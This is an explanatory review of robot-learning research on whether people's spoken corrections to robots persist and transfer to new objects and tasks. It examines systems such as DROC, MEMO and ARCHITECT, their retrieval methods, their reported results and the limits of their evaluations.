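# Whether language corrections to robots persist and transfer across tasks

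## What a correction can leave behind

A language correction is a person's remark, during or just after a robot's attempt at a task, about what the robot did wrong or should do instead. Examples include "No, open the drawer first" and "a bit to the left". Roboticists like this way of teaching because talking requires no special equipment, skill or physical strength. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* that the usual alternatives, steering the robot's arm by remote control or guiding it by hand, can require any of these. But a robot that recovers after a correction may not have learned anything from it.

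*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that brings a glass of water to someone working at a table and sets it beside a laptop, near the table's edge. The person says, "Not there." If the robot moves the glass and brings another drink the next day, it may choose the same bad spot because it retained nothing from the remark. It may avoid the spot with a glass of water but not with a mug of coffee, or fail to avoid a similar spot on the desk in the next room. Or it may avoid places that the person would have been happy with.

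Four terms distinguish these outcomes. Persistence means that the correction still changes the robot's behaviour after the episode (one attempt at a task) in which the person gave it. Transfer means that the correction improves behaviour on objects, scenes or tasks other than the one corrected. Reach, which some authors call "scope", is the set of later situations to which the robot applies the correction. Unwanted carryover, which language-model researchers call overgeneralization, means that the robot applies the correction in a situation the speaker did not mean it for.

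A person who says "Not there" may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge of the table, and both rules explain the objection equally well. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot becomes fine under the laptop rule but stays just as bad under the edge rule. Zhang and colleagues, who treat the choice between rules as a formal learning problem, point out that a narrow reading of the correction lets the robot repeat its mistake in a new scene, while a broad one rules out acceptable actions.

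### Why most corrections disappear

A robot's policy is the program or neural network that chooses its actions from what it observes. In many recent systems, a large language model, which is a network trained to continue text, handles part of this by writing short programs for the robot to run. The model responds to its context, the text it can read when it answers, including the task, some examples and the conversation so far. A correction typed into the conversation joins the context, and the next program usually reflects it, but the network itself doesn't change. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* that the feedback therefore matters only as long as it fits in the context, and that earlier remarks drop out in a long exchange.

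Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, criticized earlier systems for handling only the immediate response to a correction. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*. They write that many approaches use a correction once to update the policy and then in effect discard it, so people have to correct similar failures again in the next session.

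A vision-language-action model (VLA), a different kind of policy, is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions directly. Developers usually build one by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Once the robot is in use, the weights normally stay fixed, and engineers call the policy frozen. Spoken corrections do not change a frozen policy's weights.

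### What one sentence can fix

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested how much a single remark from a person can improve a frozen VLA's performance. Two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, attempted 90 other LIBERO tasks, and one annotator labelled each of the 133 combinations of policy and instruction that produced a failure. The policy had misread a spatial phrase such as "the middle bowl" in about half of them and picked the wrong object in a little under a quarter. In a similar share, it had reached the right target but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. In the few that remained, it had finished the first step and abandoned the second. The researchers designed their correction only for errors of distance and force, where the target and the plan are already right.

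In this method, a person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes a one-sentence correction, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size (more) and a time window. During that window, the software adds a small push *δ* to the policy's action *a*, so the robot executes *a* + *δ*. "More" means 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. The push rises from zero and falls back to zero, after which the robot follows the policy's output alone. The software replays the same push on later attempts at the task.

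On a real robot arm, corrections helped with picking up and placing objects but not with folding a shirt or stacking boxes. π0.5 had scored 95% on picking and placing in the workspace where its developers had fine-tuned it. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it succeeded in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions with the same object and 2 of 30 with a new object. One corrective sentence for each failing run of ten trials, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised these figures to 30, 30 and 24. Folding and stacking stayed at 0 of 30 with and without a correction because the policy lost track of the plan. In simulation, corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar tasks, though only four of the unfamiliar instructions had a correction. The researchers did not compare these retries with retries without a correction, so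 luck accounts for some of the rescues.

By the definition above, the correction persists, since one sentence served ten trials, but it persists only as a recording. Kwon and colleagues write that "nothing is learned", and every new shift or task needs a new sentence. The 24 of 30 result with a new object is not transfer, because a person wrote new sentences for those runs. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it remains open how well ordinary users would judge the size and timing of a miss.

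A correction prompted by one failed attempt can break other attempts at the same task that would have succeeded. If a policy fails a share *p* of its attempts, replaying a correction on every attempt changes the success rate by *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *b*, where *r* is the share of failures the correction rescues and *b* the share of successes it breaks. For a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door, the researchers replayed the push on all 50 attempts. It rescued 5 of 9 failures and broke 8 of 41 successes, a net loss of three. The simulation totals leave out this kind of damage because the push ran only after a failure in those tests.

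### Where something can be kept

To do better than a replay, a system has to keep the correction, or something made from it, in a form that influences its later behaviour.

Some systems keep text or code outside the model. In Zha and colleagues' system, a language model condenses the dialogue into a short entry, such as a rule, a preference, or the distance to pull a drawer. For each new task, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Chen and colleagues similarly store short rules and pieces of code, but show the model the whole collection whenever it writes a new program. An advantage of such stores is that people can read them and delete entries. But Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *RLVF*, a study of text models, that as remarks pile up in the prompt, processing them all takes a lot of computation and it becomes hard to tell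 which ones apply.

A correction can also be stored in the policy's weights. Liu and colleagues turn a correction into new training examples, which pair what the robot saw before the mistake with the action it should have taken, and then retrain the policy on them. Afterwards the robot needs no reminder. Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect wider transfer from retraining, which is that language models tend to generalize from their context by similarity to the examples in it, and from training more by rule. That expectation comes from research on text and has to be tested on each robot system. The drawback of retraining is that a particular correction is hard to find in the weights or remove.

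The last option is to train an ability to follow corrections. In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a network on many simulated tasks, each with several rounds of attempt and correction, until it was good at improving its next attempt, an approach called meta-learning. The network starts each new task with an empty record of attempts and corrections, so it keeps the skill of using corrections but not the particular corrections someone gave on the previous task. Such a robot may need fewer corrections to get a task right and still need the same correction every day. This skill is easily misreported as memory, and testing for each requires a different experiment.

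### How far a sentence should travel

Where a correction is stored does not determine how widely it applies. "Move to the left" applies only in the moment. Liu and colleagues point out that it makes sense when the goal is on the robot's left but is useless, taken literally, when the goal is on the right, so the robot should keep something like "move towards the goal" instead. "You have only one arm" holds for every task the robot will do with that body. "I prefer milk to coke" holds across many tasks but only for the person who said it, since a guest may prefer coke. Zha and colleagues sort their stored entries in roughly this way. Their system can retrieve user preferences and facts about the robot for any task, but it ties a grip position or a pulling distance to a kind of task or object.

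The wording of a remark seldom shows which kind it is. In Zha and colleagues' main example, a robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and reaches for the scissors before opening it. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." The lesson worth keeping is that the robot has one arm and cannot open a drawer with its hand full, but the sentence does not mention arms. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, 2026) starts from "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", which names one object although the speaker probably cares about other electronics as well.

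Stating when a correction applies does not always confine it to those cases. Stephan and colleagues found that language models given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in their prompt also followed it where it was irrelevant.

The form of a sentence still gives some evidence of how widely it applies. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which give information about what is good or bad. In their mushroom-picking game, a mushroom's worth is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms, such as the spotted red one, so a listener in a patch without it can only choose at random. A description gives the value of one feature, for instance that blue is worth −2, which helps in any patch with a blue mushroom.

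Whether an instruction or a description works better depends on how long the listener will act alone. Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices ahead the horizon, *H*. The value of a sentence is 1/*H* times its benefit in the present patch plus (1 − 1/*H*) times its average benefit in future patches. In their simulations, instructions did better when *H* = 1 and only the present patch counted, while descriptions did better as *H* grew and future patches came to dominate. A listener can also use the form of a sentence to infer the speaker's horizon. An instruction suggests that the speaker had the present case in mind, and a description suggests that the speaker was thinking further ahead, so the listener should generalize less from an instruction than from a description.

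Ninety-nine participants advised imaginary tourists, making 2,772 choices from menus of instructions and descriptions. Much as the model predicts, they favoured instructions when the tourist would visit a single patch and descriptions when more patches lay ahead. A simulated listener that inferred the horizon (the number of patches to be visited) from the sentence earned an average reward of 0.94 in future patches, against 0.79 for one that took the words literally. A listener that always assumed a short horizon earned 0.83, and one that always assumed a long horizon earned 0.91.

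That experiment was quite different from correcting a robot in a kitchen. The participants picked sentences from a menu, knew how many patches the tourist would visit, and gave advice beforehand, whereas a correction reacts to a mistake. Most corrections to robots are phrased as instructions, so a listener of this kind would read them narrowly. That reading would be right for "Move to the left", but it would miss what "You should open the drawer first" implies about the robot having only one arm. "You have only one arm" describes what the robot can do, so it is neither an instruction nor a description of what is good. Sumers and colleagues leave descriptions of the effects of actions to future research.

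### Four tests

"The robot learned from the correction" can therefore mean several things, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others. Four tests distinguish them.

1. The same task again. The robot starts a new episode, with the earlier conversation cleared and no new remark. The comparison has to be with an uncorrected robot that also gets another try, since some second attempts succeed by chance.
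2. A new object. The robot does the same kind of task with something it has not received a correction about, and the old correction has to do the work. If a person supplies a new one, as in the xArm7 trials, the result is about the method of correcting and not about transfer.
3. A new task. The scissors and the drawer should help when the robot has to put a plate in a closed cupboard. Success rates are one measure here, and the number of further corrections a person has to give is another.
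4. A situation where the correction should not apply. Distant cases are too easy. Stephan and colleagues took the feedback that a model should answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, and tested it with a question about the Haitian revolution, but also with one about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which resembles the intended cases and calls for an ordinary answer. For the glass of water, if the laptop was the reason for the objection, the matching test is the original spot after somebody has moved the laptop away.

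## Storing distilled corrections and retrieving them: DROC

Zha and colleagues call their system DROC, short for Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections. "Online" means that the person speaks while the robot is working, and "distillation" means condensing the exchange into short entries. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 large language model, does all the language processing. Zha and colleagues did not retrain it, so whatever the robot carries from one task to the next has to go through the store of entries.

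### From instruction to code

DROC uses GPT-4 in two roles before anyone gives a correction. As the task planner, GPT-4 breaks an instruction such as "put the scissors in the top drawer" into a list of skills, each a short phrase like "open the top drawer" or "pick up the scissors". As the skill composer, it turns each phrase into a few lines of code for the robot to run, an approach borrowed from an earlier system, Code as Policies.

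The planner's prompt (the text GPT-4 receives) contains worked examples, a numbered list of constraints, the recorded state of each object, and the instruction. Zha and colleagues show a prompt in which the robot has to put a spoon into a drawer when the top drawer is closed and the bottom one is open. Two initial constraints limit each step to one object and specify how to treat ambiguous instructions. Another, "Tablewares should be put in the top drawer", is the kind that the system can add later. Because of this constraint, the plan begins by opening the top drawer instead of using the one that is already open.

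The code for opening a drawer is short too. It gets a grasp position from the vision software, moves the gripper there, closes it on the handle and moves back by the pull distance. A stored lesson can supply numbers such as the pull distance.

GPT-4 tracks object states without using the camera, because Zha and colleagues found that the open-source models available for describing the scene were sensitive to viewpoint and object position. Every state starts as "N/A", and GPT-4 updates the list after the robot completes a skill or someone corrects the robot. The planner therefore starts a session with no record of whether the drawer is open, and if a person shuts a drawer by hand between tasks, the record is wrong.

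### Sorting a correction

In the scissors example, the person interrupts three times. The person says, "You should open the drawer first", and the robot goes for the drawer but misses the handle. The person then says, "Move a little bit to the right", and "a bit more". To act on these remarks, the system needs information about the original plan, whose right the person means, and what the robot did a moment ago.

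DROC's correction handler uses GPT-4 to label each correction as plan-level or skill-level. Plan-level corrections change which steps the robot takes and in what order, and skill-level corrections change how it carries out one step. "You should open the drawer first" is plan-level, so the handler sends it to the planner with the current skill and the old plan, and the planner writes a new plan that starts with opening the drawer.

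"A bit more" is a skill-level correction, and GPT-4 has to write new code for the movement. The handler first shows GPT-4 the remark alone to determine which earlier interaction, if any, it depends on. "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "Now you can continue" on the initial one, and "Move right a little bit" on neither. (Zha and colleagues mention four such categories but name only three.) Only the relevant part of the history goes into the prompt for the new code. Zha and colleagues argue that a long history makes that part harder to find.

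Zha and colleagues noticed that people mostly give directions relative to the object. When the robot is opening a drawer, for example, "move forward a bit" means towards the drawer. GPT-4 receives geometric facts about the object, such as which way its surface faces, and chooses between the object's frame of reference and a fixed one. It also scales vague distances to the object's size. Using the object's frame helps with later reuse as well as the immediate fix, since an offset measured from a drawer handle still makes sense after somebody has moved the drawer.

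### What goes into the store

When the robot has completed the skill, or the person has accepted the new plan, the knowledge extractor sends GPT-4 the full exchange with a prompt to extract what is worth keeping. The prompt has GPT-4 first identify which types of knowledge would carry over to similar tasks, then find their values. For opening a drawer, the types might be a grasp position and a pull distance, and the values are the ones that finally worked. The gripper's final position is useful next time, unlike a correction such as "a bit more", which means nothing once the gripper has reached the handle.

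The software saves the result in a dictionary, a data structure in which it can look up entries by task name. Plan-level entries include constraints on the task ("the scissors cannot be put in a full drawer"), constraints on the robot and user preferences. Skill-level entries include gripper positions, pull distances and the object's label and appearance. If the user has clarified an ambiguous reference, the software also stores which object they meant as a constraint.

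The three remarks about the scissors therefore produce two kinds of entry. "You should open the drawer first" becomes the constraint about having one arm, and the two nudges become a grasp position stored under opening the top drawer.

How GPT-4 summarises a correction largely determines which later tasks it can help with. A rule about having one arm helps with any door or lid, while "Open the drawer before picking up the scissors" would be an equally faithful summary of the remark but would not help with a cupboard. Nothing in the conversation indicates which version to prefer, so GPT-4 chooses based on its general knowledge of arms and drawers and the examples in its prompt.

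### Finding an entry again

Given a new task, DROC filters its stored entries first by meaning and then by appearance. To filter by meaning, it prompts GPT-4 with a list of the robot's past tasks to identify any in the same category as the new one. In Zha and colleagues' example, the list contains opening the top drawer, picking up scissors, putting a mug on a shelf and picking up a yellow marker. For "Pick up the spoon", the correct matches are picking up the scissors and picking up the marker.

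Matching tasks by meaning is often not enough to get the physical details right. A robot might need to open a drawer with a horizontal handle when some of its stored experience comes from drawers with knobs. All of these tasks are called "open the drawer", but a grip that suits a knob may fail on a horizontal handle. DROC therefore compares an image of the new handle with stored images and retrieves the entry whose image looks most similar. It uses DINO-V2, a vision network that converts images into lists of numbers for comparison, because shape and state usually matter more than texture when handling objects. When the object's name describes its appearance, as in "the white drawer", DROC can match the words against the images with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions.

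Robot constraints and user preferences are exempt from this narrowing, but the planner may not receive all of them every time. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the released code, describe one function that appends plan-level constraints to a numbered list and another that selects the relevant ones by meaning. So DROC relies on GPT-4's judgement of relevance to keep these lessons from being applied to tasks they don't suit.

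A retrieved entry can change a plan or supply a number for a movement. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* that the robot is still limited to the skills it started with.

### Counting corrections

Zha and colleagues state the robot's goal as a quantity to minimise. If a person needs *J*ₖ corrections to get the robot through task *k*, then over *N* tasks the average is

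*J̄* = (1/*N*) Σ *J*ₖ, with *k* running from 1 to *N*.

The DROC paper calls the average number of corrections per task the amortized number of corrections, *J̄*, because corrections on the first task can reduce the number needed on later ones. A robot that needs six corrections on its first drawer, two on the second and one on the third has a *J̄* of 3. If it forgot everything and needed six each time, its *J̄* would be 6.

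This is a sensible measure of the work a person has to do, and it can capture both persistence and transfer, depending on whether the later tasks repeat the earlier one. But it counts "a bit more" the same as a remark that overturns the whole plan. Mistakes that the person doesn't notice or bother to mention count as zero, and a misapplied preference could easily be one of them. The average also depends on which tasks are included. If the old lesson applies to every later task, the system that applies lessons most widely will tend to score best, because the set includes no tasks where applying the lesson would be a mistake.

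### The same skill with new objects

The experiments used a Franka Emika Panda, a single robot arm, at a real table. Five tasks tested skill-level corrections:

- opening a drawer
- putting scissors in a drawer
- putting tape in a drawer
- picking up an object
- hanging a cup on a rack

In the first iteration of a task, a person corrected the robot until it succeeded. The researchers then moved the objects, or swapped them for others of the same kind, and ran two more iterations with the distilled knowledge in the store. The results are averages over six rounds.

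In the first iteration, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, which treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. After two iterations, DROC needed few or none. Zha and colleagues attribute the first-iteration gap to DROC's better handling of corrections, which probably explains most of it. But they also compare DROC's initial corrections with those of a version with "no initial history", and attribute the difference to distilled knowledge. That comparison implies that the full system already held some earlier entries in its first iteration. If so, memory also contributed to the gap with Code as Policies.

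Three of the authors gave all the corrections, and the same person corrected a given task throughout to keep the feedback consistent. They knew how the system worked, and may have become better at correcting a task by the third time they saw it. A drop in the number of corrections DROC needs from one iteration to the next may therefore reflect the person's learning as well as the robot's. It is fairer to compare DROC with a memoryless system at the same iteration.

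On the *DROC* project website, Zha, Cui and colleagues list demonstrations that each pair a corrected task with a later one. In the demonstration of persistence, the robot was corrected while opening the top white drawer, then needed five fewer corrections to open the same drawer in a different place. In demonstrations with different objects, it needed six fewer corrections going from the middle white drawer to the top grey one, one fewer from a pen to a spoon, and three fewer from a medium roll of tape to a large one.

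Longer tasks had bigger savings. Moving from putting red scissors in the top white drawer to putting black scissors in the middle one saved ten corrections, and moving from black scissors and a white drawer to blue tape and a grey drawer saved nine. The website gives only the decrease for these pairs, not the counts before and after, so it is unclear whether a saving of ten is a larger share than a saving of five. The two tasks in a pair may also differ in difficulty, since a spoon, for example, might be easier to grasp than a pen.

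The paper has a better test of transfer between objects. For picking things up, the researchers let DROC reuse its history with other objects, and for putting tape in a drawer, they let it reuse what it had learned from putting scissors in the top white drawer. DROC needed fewer corrections with this additional history than without it on the same task, so unequal task difficulty can't explain the difference. It's unclear how far this transfer extends, since both drawer tasks involve pulling open a drawer and dropping in a small object.

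### Lessons that change the plan

The plan-level experiments are a harder test of whether a correction transfers. A person corrects the robot on one task, the system distils the lesson, and the robot then attempts a task with a different name and often different objects. The paper lists seven such pairs of tasks, grouped by the kind of lesson, and the researchers ran each pair three times. They compared DROC with a version that saved and retrieved whole plans without distilling anything from them. The table gives one example of each kind of lesson, with the average number of corrections across all the test tasks of that kind.

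| Kind of lesson | Corrected task | Stored lesson | Test task | DROC | Saved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | Put scissors in drawer | The user wants stationery in the white drawer | Clean the table | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Heat milk in the fridge | The robot has only one hand | Slice a carrot | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Put shoes on rack | The same types of clothing go in the same place | Sort clothes into shelf | 0 | 1.5 |
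| Scene information | Place book on shelf | The white shelf is full | Put DVD on shelf | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The carrot row tests the lesson about having one hand, which introduced the scissors example. The robot learned it while fetching milk and had to use it when planning how to slice a carrot. A saved plan for heating milk has no steps worth copying for a carrot, so anything that carries over must be the rule. This is the paper's strongest evidence that distillation adds something to plain storage, and the most direct case of one remark helping with a different task.

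However, DROC saved only between 0.5 and 1.5 corrections per task, and the paper's table gives no measure of spread. The website lists two test pairs of each kind, including an eighth pair in which the robot brings a pen and later has to cut paper in half. With two pairs and three trials each, an average of 0.5 would be three corrections in six trials. That could mean that a lesson works about half the time, or that one pair never needs a correction and the other always needs one. These two problems would need different fixes.

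The comparison is also between two systems that both have memory. It shows that a distilled rule works better than a saved plan, but it doesn't measure how many corrections a robot with an empty memory would have needed. Saved plans might be better than nothing, or they might mislead the planner, in which case part of DROC's advantage comes from the harm they do to the baseline.

### Picking the right cup

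Only one experiment in the paper stores knowledge that DROC could easily retrieve by mistake. The robot has to hang cups on a rack. It can hang an upside-down cup directly, but has to flip an upright one first. DROC was given two sets of knowledge, from cups that differed in both orientation and colour. For another cup, it had to retrieve the knowledge that matched the cup's orientation, regardless of colour. A version without visual retrieval needed more corrections.

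Confusing the two memories would matter because the procedures are quite different. According to Zha and colleagues' website, the robot needed 10 corrections to learn to hang the flipped cup and 24 for the upright cup. In the demonstration, the robot was next given a flipped green cup, and DROC retrieved the right entry, which saved one correction. If that saving is counted from the flipped cup's 10 corrections, the robot still needed nine, so retrieving the right memory was not enough to give it a working skill.

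The cup test checks whether the system picks the better of two memories when one fits, but not what happens when neither does. As Zha and colleagues describe it, visual retrieval returns the most similar entry in the right category, and they mention no minimum similarity. For a cup lying on its side, the system would presumably retrieve the instructions from one of those two memories.

The plan-level tests provide even less evidence about unwanted carryover. Each test pairs a lesson with a task where the lesson is right, so a system that applied every stored rule to every task could do just as well. Preferences and robot constraints are most at risk of being misapplied because they are available for any task. The rule about having one hand holds unless the robot's hardware changes, but "The user doesn't drink black coffee", which DROC learned from bringing a cup of coffee and used when making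 one, could be misapplied when a visitor asks for coffee.

### What a test of wrong retrieval would need

Zhang and colleagues point out that every learner applies its corrections to some range of cases, whether or not its designers chose that range. In DROC, the range depends on the wording of the stored entry and the two kinds of similarity used to retrieve it. A case where the correction should not apply is therefore a fair test only if it resembles the corrected case in those respects.

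A simple variation on the scissors example would help show which rule DROC stored. After the correction, somebody leaves the drawer open, the system records that it is open, and the person again asks the robot to put the scissors in. If DROC stored a rule about having one hand, the robot should pick up the scissors straight away, but if it stored a rule about opening drawers first, the robot may try to open the drawer again. The original experiment can't distinguish between these rules because both produce the right plan when the drawer is closed.

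For preferences, the test could keep the task and change the person, as with the visitor's coffee. For skills, it could use two drawers with identical handles, one of which has to be pulled out much further than the other. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval by meaning and appearance can be insufficient in cases like this, because the right choice depends on an object's geometry or physical properties, and they suggest storing that information too.

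The store would also have to be reasonably full. In the plan-level trials, the robot went from a corrected task to its matching test with the lesson from that task, so retrieval was unlikely to fail. After a few months in a household, the store might contain hundreds of entries, many of them about drawers.

Each test task should be run twice, once with the store and once with an empty one, to see whether remembering reduces or increases the number of corrections. On tasks where the lesson doesn't apply, a good memory would make no difference, and more corrections with the store would mean that the person had to talk the robot out of something it had learned earlier. Since people let some mistakes pass, somebody should also judge the finished task. If a remembered lesson saves one correction where it fits and adds one where it doesn't, memory lowers *J̄* only when the fitting tasks outnumber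 the others. The published pairs contain no tasks where the lesson doesn't fit, so they can't show how close a real household comes to an even split.

Recording which entries reached the planner in each run would help explain errors. A robot that brings a visitor milky coffee may have retrieved a preference it should not have. Or it may have been right to retrieve the preference, since the task was about coffee, and GPT-4 then applied it even though the coffee was for someone else. Better retrieval would fix the first problem, while the second needs an entry that names the person it applies to. Zhang and colleagues tested an adapted version of DROC's plan-level memory in a simulation where requirements sometimes changed, but they replaced spoken corrections with yes-or-no verdicts, so their results do not establish how widely distilled corrections transfer.

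## Pooling many corrections into general skills: MEMO and ARCHITECT

In most of DROC's tests, the robot carried a single lesson from one task to the next. A robot in daily use would hear many remarks from several people, including some that repeat or contradict others. Two systems from 2026, MEMO and ARCHITECT, try to turn such remarks into general rules and reusable code. Christie and colleagues' MEMO (Memory Enhanced Manipulation) pools remarks from different users in a "skillbook". *A Few Words Go a Long Way* presents ARCHITECT, which keeps its lessons in a "skill library".

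### From "rotate more" to a function

In MEMO, a language model breaks a task into subtasks, names each in a fixed form such as OPEN(toaster), and writes code for it. The code can use only a few basic movements, such as grasping from above, moving to a position or turning the gripper. A person watches and can interrupt at any time.

Suppose the robot is opening the hinged door of a toaster oven. The gripper has to turn as it follows the handle, but it turns too little, so the person says, "Rotate more." Storing those two words would not help, because on the next door the robot might already be turning too far. MEMO instructs the model to relate the remark to what the robot was doing, leave out numerical positions, and paraphrase it so that it applies "across tasks and similar environments". A good entry might be, "Keep turning the gripper with the door as it swings open."

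The model saves the entry under the action and object, here OPEN(toaster), or under the key GENERAL if the advice applies to any task. One remark can produce both kinds of entry. In an example from MEMO's prompt, the model saves advice about the handle under OPEN(cabinet) and a rule under GENERAL that the robot needs to grasp sliding doors from the side.

The robot then tries the subtask again with the new entry in its context. If nobody interrupts, MEMO treats the attempt as a success and has the model turn the code into a template by replacing fixed coordinates with variables. The toaster code could become `open_door(handle_position, angle)`, which the robot could call for a microwave with different values. The instructions forbid fixed positions but don't mention fixed angles, so the model may leave the toaster's angle fixed in the code, even though the angle is what the person corrected.

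### Retrieving and merging entries

When the robot plans a later subtask, MEMO compares its action and object with those attached to each entry. A small language network converts each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. The score of an entry *v* for a query *q* is a weighted average of the two similarities:

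*r*(*q*, *v*) = [*λ*₁ cos(*q*ₐ, *v*ₐ) + *λ*₂ cos(*q*ₒ, *v*ₒ)] / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)

Here *a* is the action and *o* is the object. In an invented example, the robot has to open a microwave, and the skillbook has one entry about opening a toaster and one about wiping a microwave. The two objects have a similarity of 0.6 and the two actions 0.2. With *λ*₁ = 3 and *λ*₂ = 1, the toaster entry scores 0.9 and the wiping entry 0.4. With the weights swapped, they score 0.7 and 0.8, so the robot would retrieve the wiping entry first. In the user study, MEMO also labelled each entry with the scene, but this score doesn't include the scene.

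After the robot finishes working, MEMO groups entries that have the same embedding, and a language model rewrites each group as a shorter list. The model also receives any matching code template, which came from an attempt that nobody interrupted. The researchers therefore expect good advice to agree with the template and want the model to drop conflicting remarks. Their published prompt has instructions to merge repeats and keep every feature of the motion, but none to delete contradictions, so the model has to infer that from the template.

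Successful code is a reasonable way to settle disagreements about how to move, but it is poor evidence about preferences. If most people tell the robot to approach a fridge handle from the side and one person says from above, a program that opened the fridge from the side is fair evidence against that person's advice. If one person wants the forks on the left and another wants them on the right, a program that once set the table for the first person could lead the model to delete the second person's wish. The keys have no place for the speaker's name. Code with a mistake that the person overlooks also becomes a template and influences which remarks are kept.

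### Does MEMO learn new skills?

Christie and colleagues object that DROC is limited to the skills it started with. This is partly fair, because a stored pull distance is useful only to a skill that involves pulling. But DROC has no fixed list of skills, since GPT-4 writes code for each new skill phrase, and the extraction prompt that Zha and colleagues published includes a slot for the modified code or plan. Both systems are limited by the basic movements their programmers supplied. MEMO's code, for example, can open or close the gripper but can't choose how hard to squeeze. MEMO adds a step that turns working code into a function with variables and makes it available for other objects.

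To build the skillbook, 20 people gave 224 remarks on 20 simulated tasks, in half-hour sessions totalling about 12 hours. The researchers then tested MEMO on five other tasks, first in simulation with no further remarks and then on a real arm, where a person could give up to five remarks per attempt. Three of the five closely resembled training tasks: closing a bottle was similar to opening one, an oven task to a microwave task, and emptying a cabinet to emptying a fridge.

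The researchers compared MEMO with a version without clustering, a version without a skillbook, and a baseline called DROC-V, which received the same 224 remarks. They describe DROC-V as similar to MEMO but without code templates, general advice or clustering. On the real arm, they also tested π0.5 after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of all 25 tasks.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on real arm | Remarks per real attempt |
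|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 78% | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without clustering | 42% | 84% | 2.20 |
| DROC-V | 28% or 40% | 60% | 2.76 |
| No skillbook | 40% or 28% | not tested | not tested |
| π0.5 | not tested | 12% | none given |

The paper is inconsistent about the two lowest scores in simulation. The text gives 40% for the version with no skillbook and 28% for DROC-V, but a caption gives 40% for DROC-V. The caption is probably right, because the paper elsewhere reports a success rate of about 30% with an empty skillbook, which is closer to 28% than to 40%.

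If so, the simulation gives little support to the argument about new skills. Templates and general advice without clustering would have raised success by only two points over DROC-V, and clustering by another 36. Clustering uses the templates to decide what to remove, so the templates may account for some of those 36 points. On the real arm, by contrast, templates and general advice added 24 points and clustering added four, which is one attempt out of 25. No version of MEMO lacked only the templates, so the experiments can't separate the templates' contribution from that of general advice.

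The simulation results are still good evidence of transfer, because the robot received no remarks on the five test tasks and did much better with the skillbook than without it. The real-arm figures are harder to interpret because they include help during the attempts, and there was no run with an empty skillbook to show how many remarks the memory made unnecessary. They do show that remarks from simulation remained useful on a physical robot with the same set of movements.

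Clustering helped most when the robot had to pour from a can, raising success from 40% to 100% in simulation. The researchers found that it had removed material from the skillbook that was irrelevant to pouring but that the robot might have retrieved. Without clustering, MEMO did worse on this task than several of the other systems. Success without clustering also levelled off as remarks accumulated, so a larger memory is not always more useful.

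### ARCHITECT: giving the model everything

ARCHITECT uses Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's large language model, as a coding agent. The agent writes robot programs that call tools for detecting objects, proposing grasps, planning movements and answering questions about camera images. When a program fails, the person describes the problem in ordinary words. The agent also receives an execution trace, a record of what the program did, which helps it find the faulty step. It then rewrites the program and saves a skill for later.

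In one example, the person tells the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touches the shelf, not to let go if the box is high enough to fall, and not to finish while still holding it. From this the agent writes an entry called "Guarded Place on Surface", for use whenever the robot places an object on a surface of uncertain height. The entry contains code that lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the contact force reaches 5 newtons (about the weight of half a litre of water), and only then lets go. It also lists warnings, including one to raise the force slightly for soft surfaces.

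The person mentioned only a pasta box and a shelf. The agent extended the lesson to any object and any surface, and added a force, a distance and the condition about uncertain height. The person would probably have wanted this for most groceries.

ARCHITECT shows the model every skill, so the model receives a lesson about a pasta box when the next task involves a cup, even if a similarity score would have missed the connection. But it also receives irrelevant lessons, and only an entry's wording and the model's judgement limit where the entry is applied. MEMO's trouble with pouring suggests that this could become a problem in a large library. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) also shows its model every learned skill, but it derives these skills from repeated steps in accepted programs instead of from corrections. It keeps at most ten skills and recomputes the set after each accepted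 program.

### ARCHITECT's evidence on later tasks

ARCHITECT's main benchmark tests whether corrections persist on the same task. For each of eight tasks on a real robot arm, an expert gave a correction in every practice run, up to five runs. The researchers then tested the resulting policy ten times, moving the objects and rewording the instruction. ARCHITECT succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts, compared with 30 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections. π0.5 succeeded in 29 and Code as Policies in 14, although π0.5 did better than ARCHITECT at putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket.

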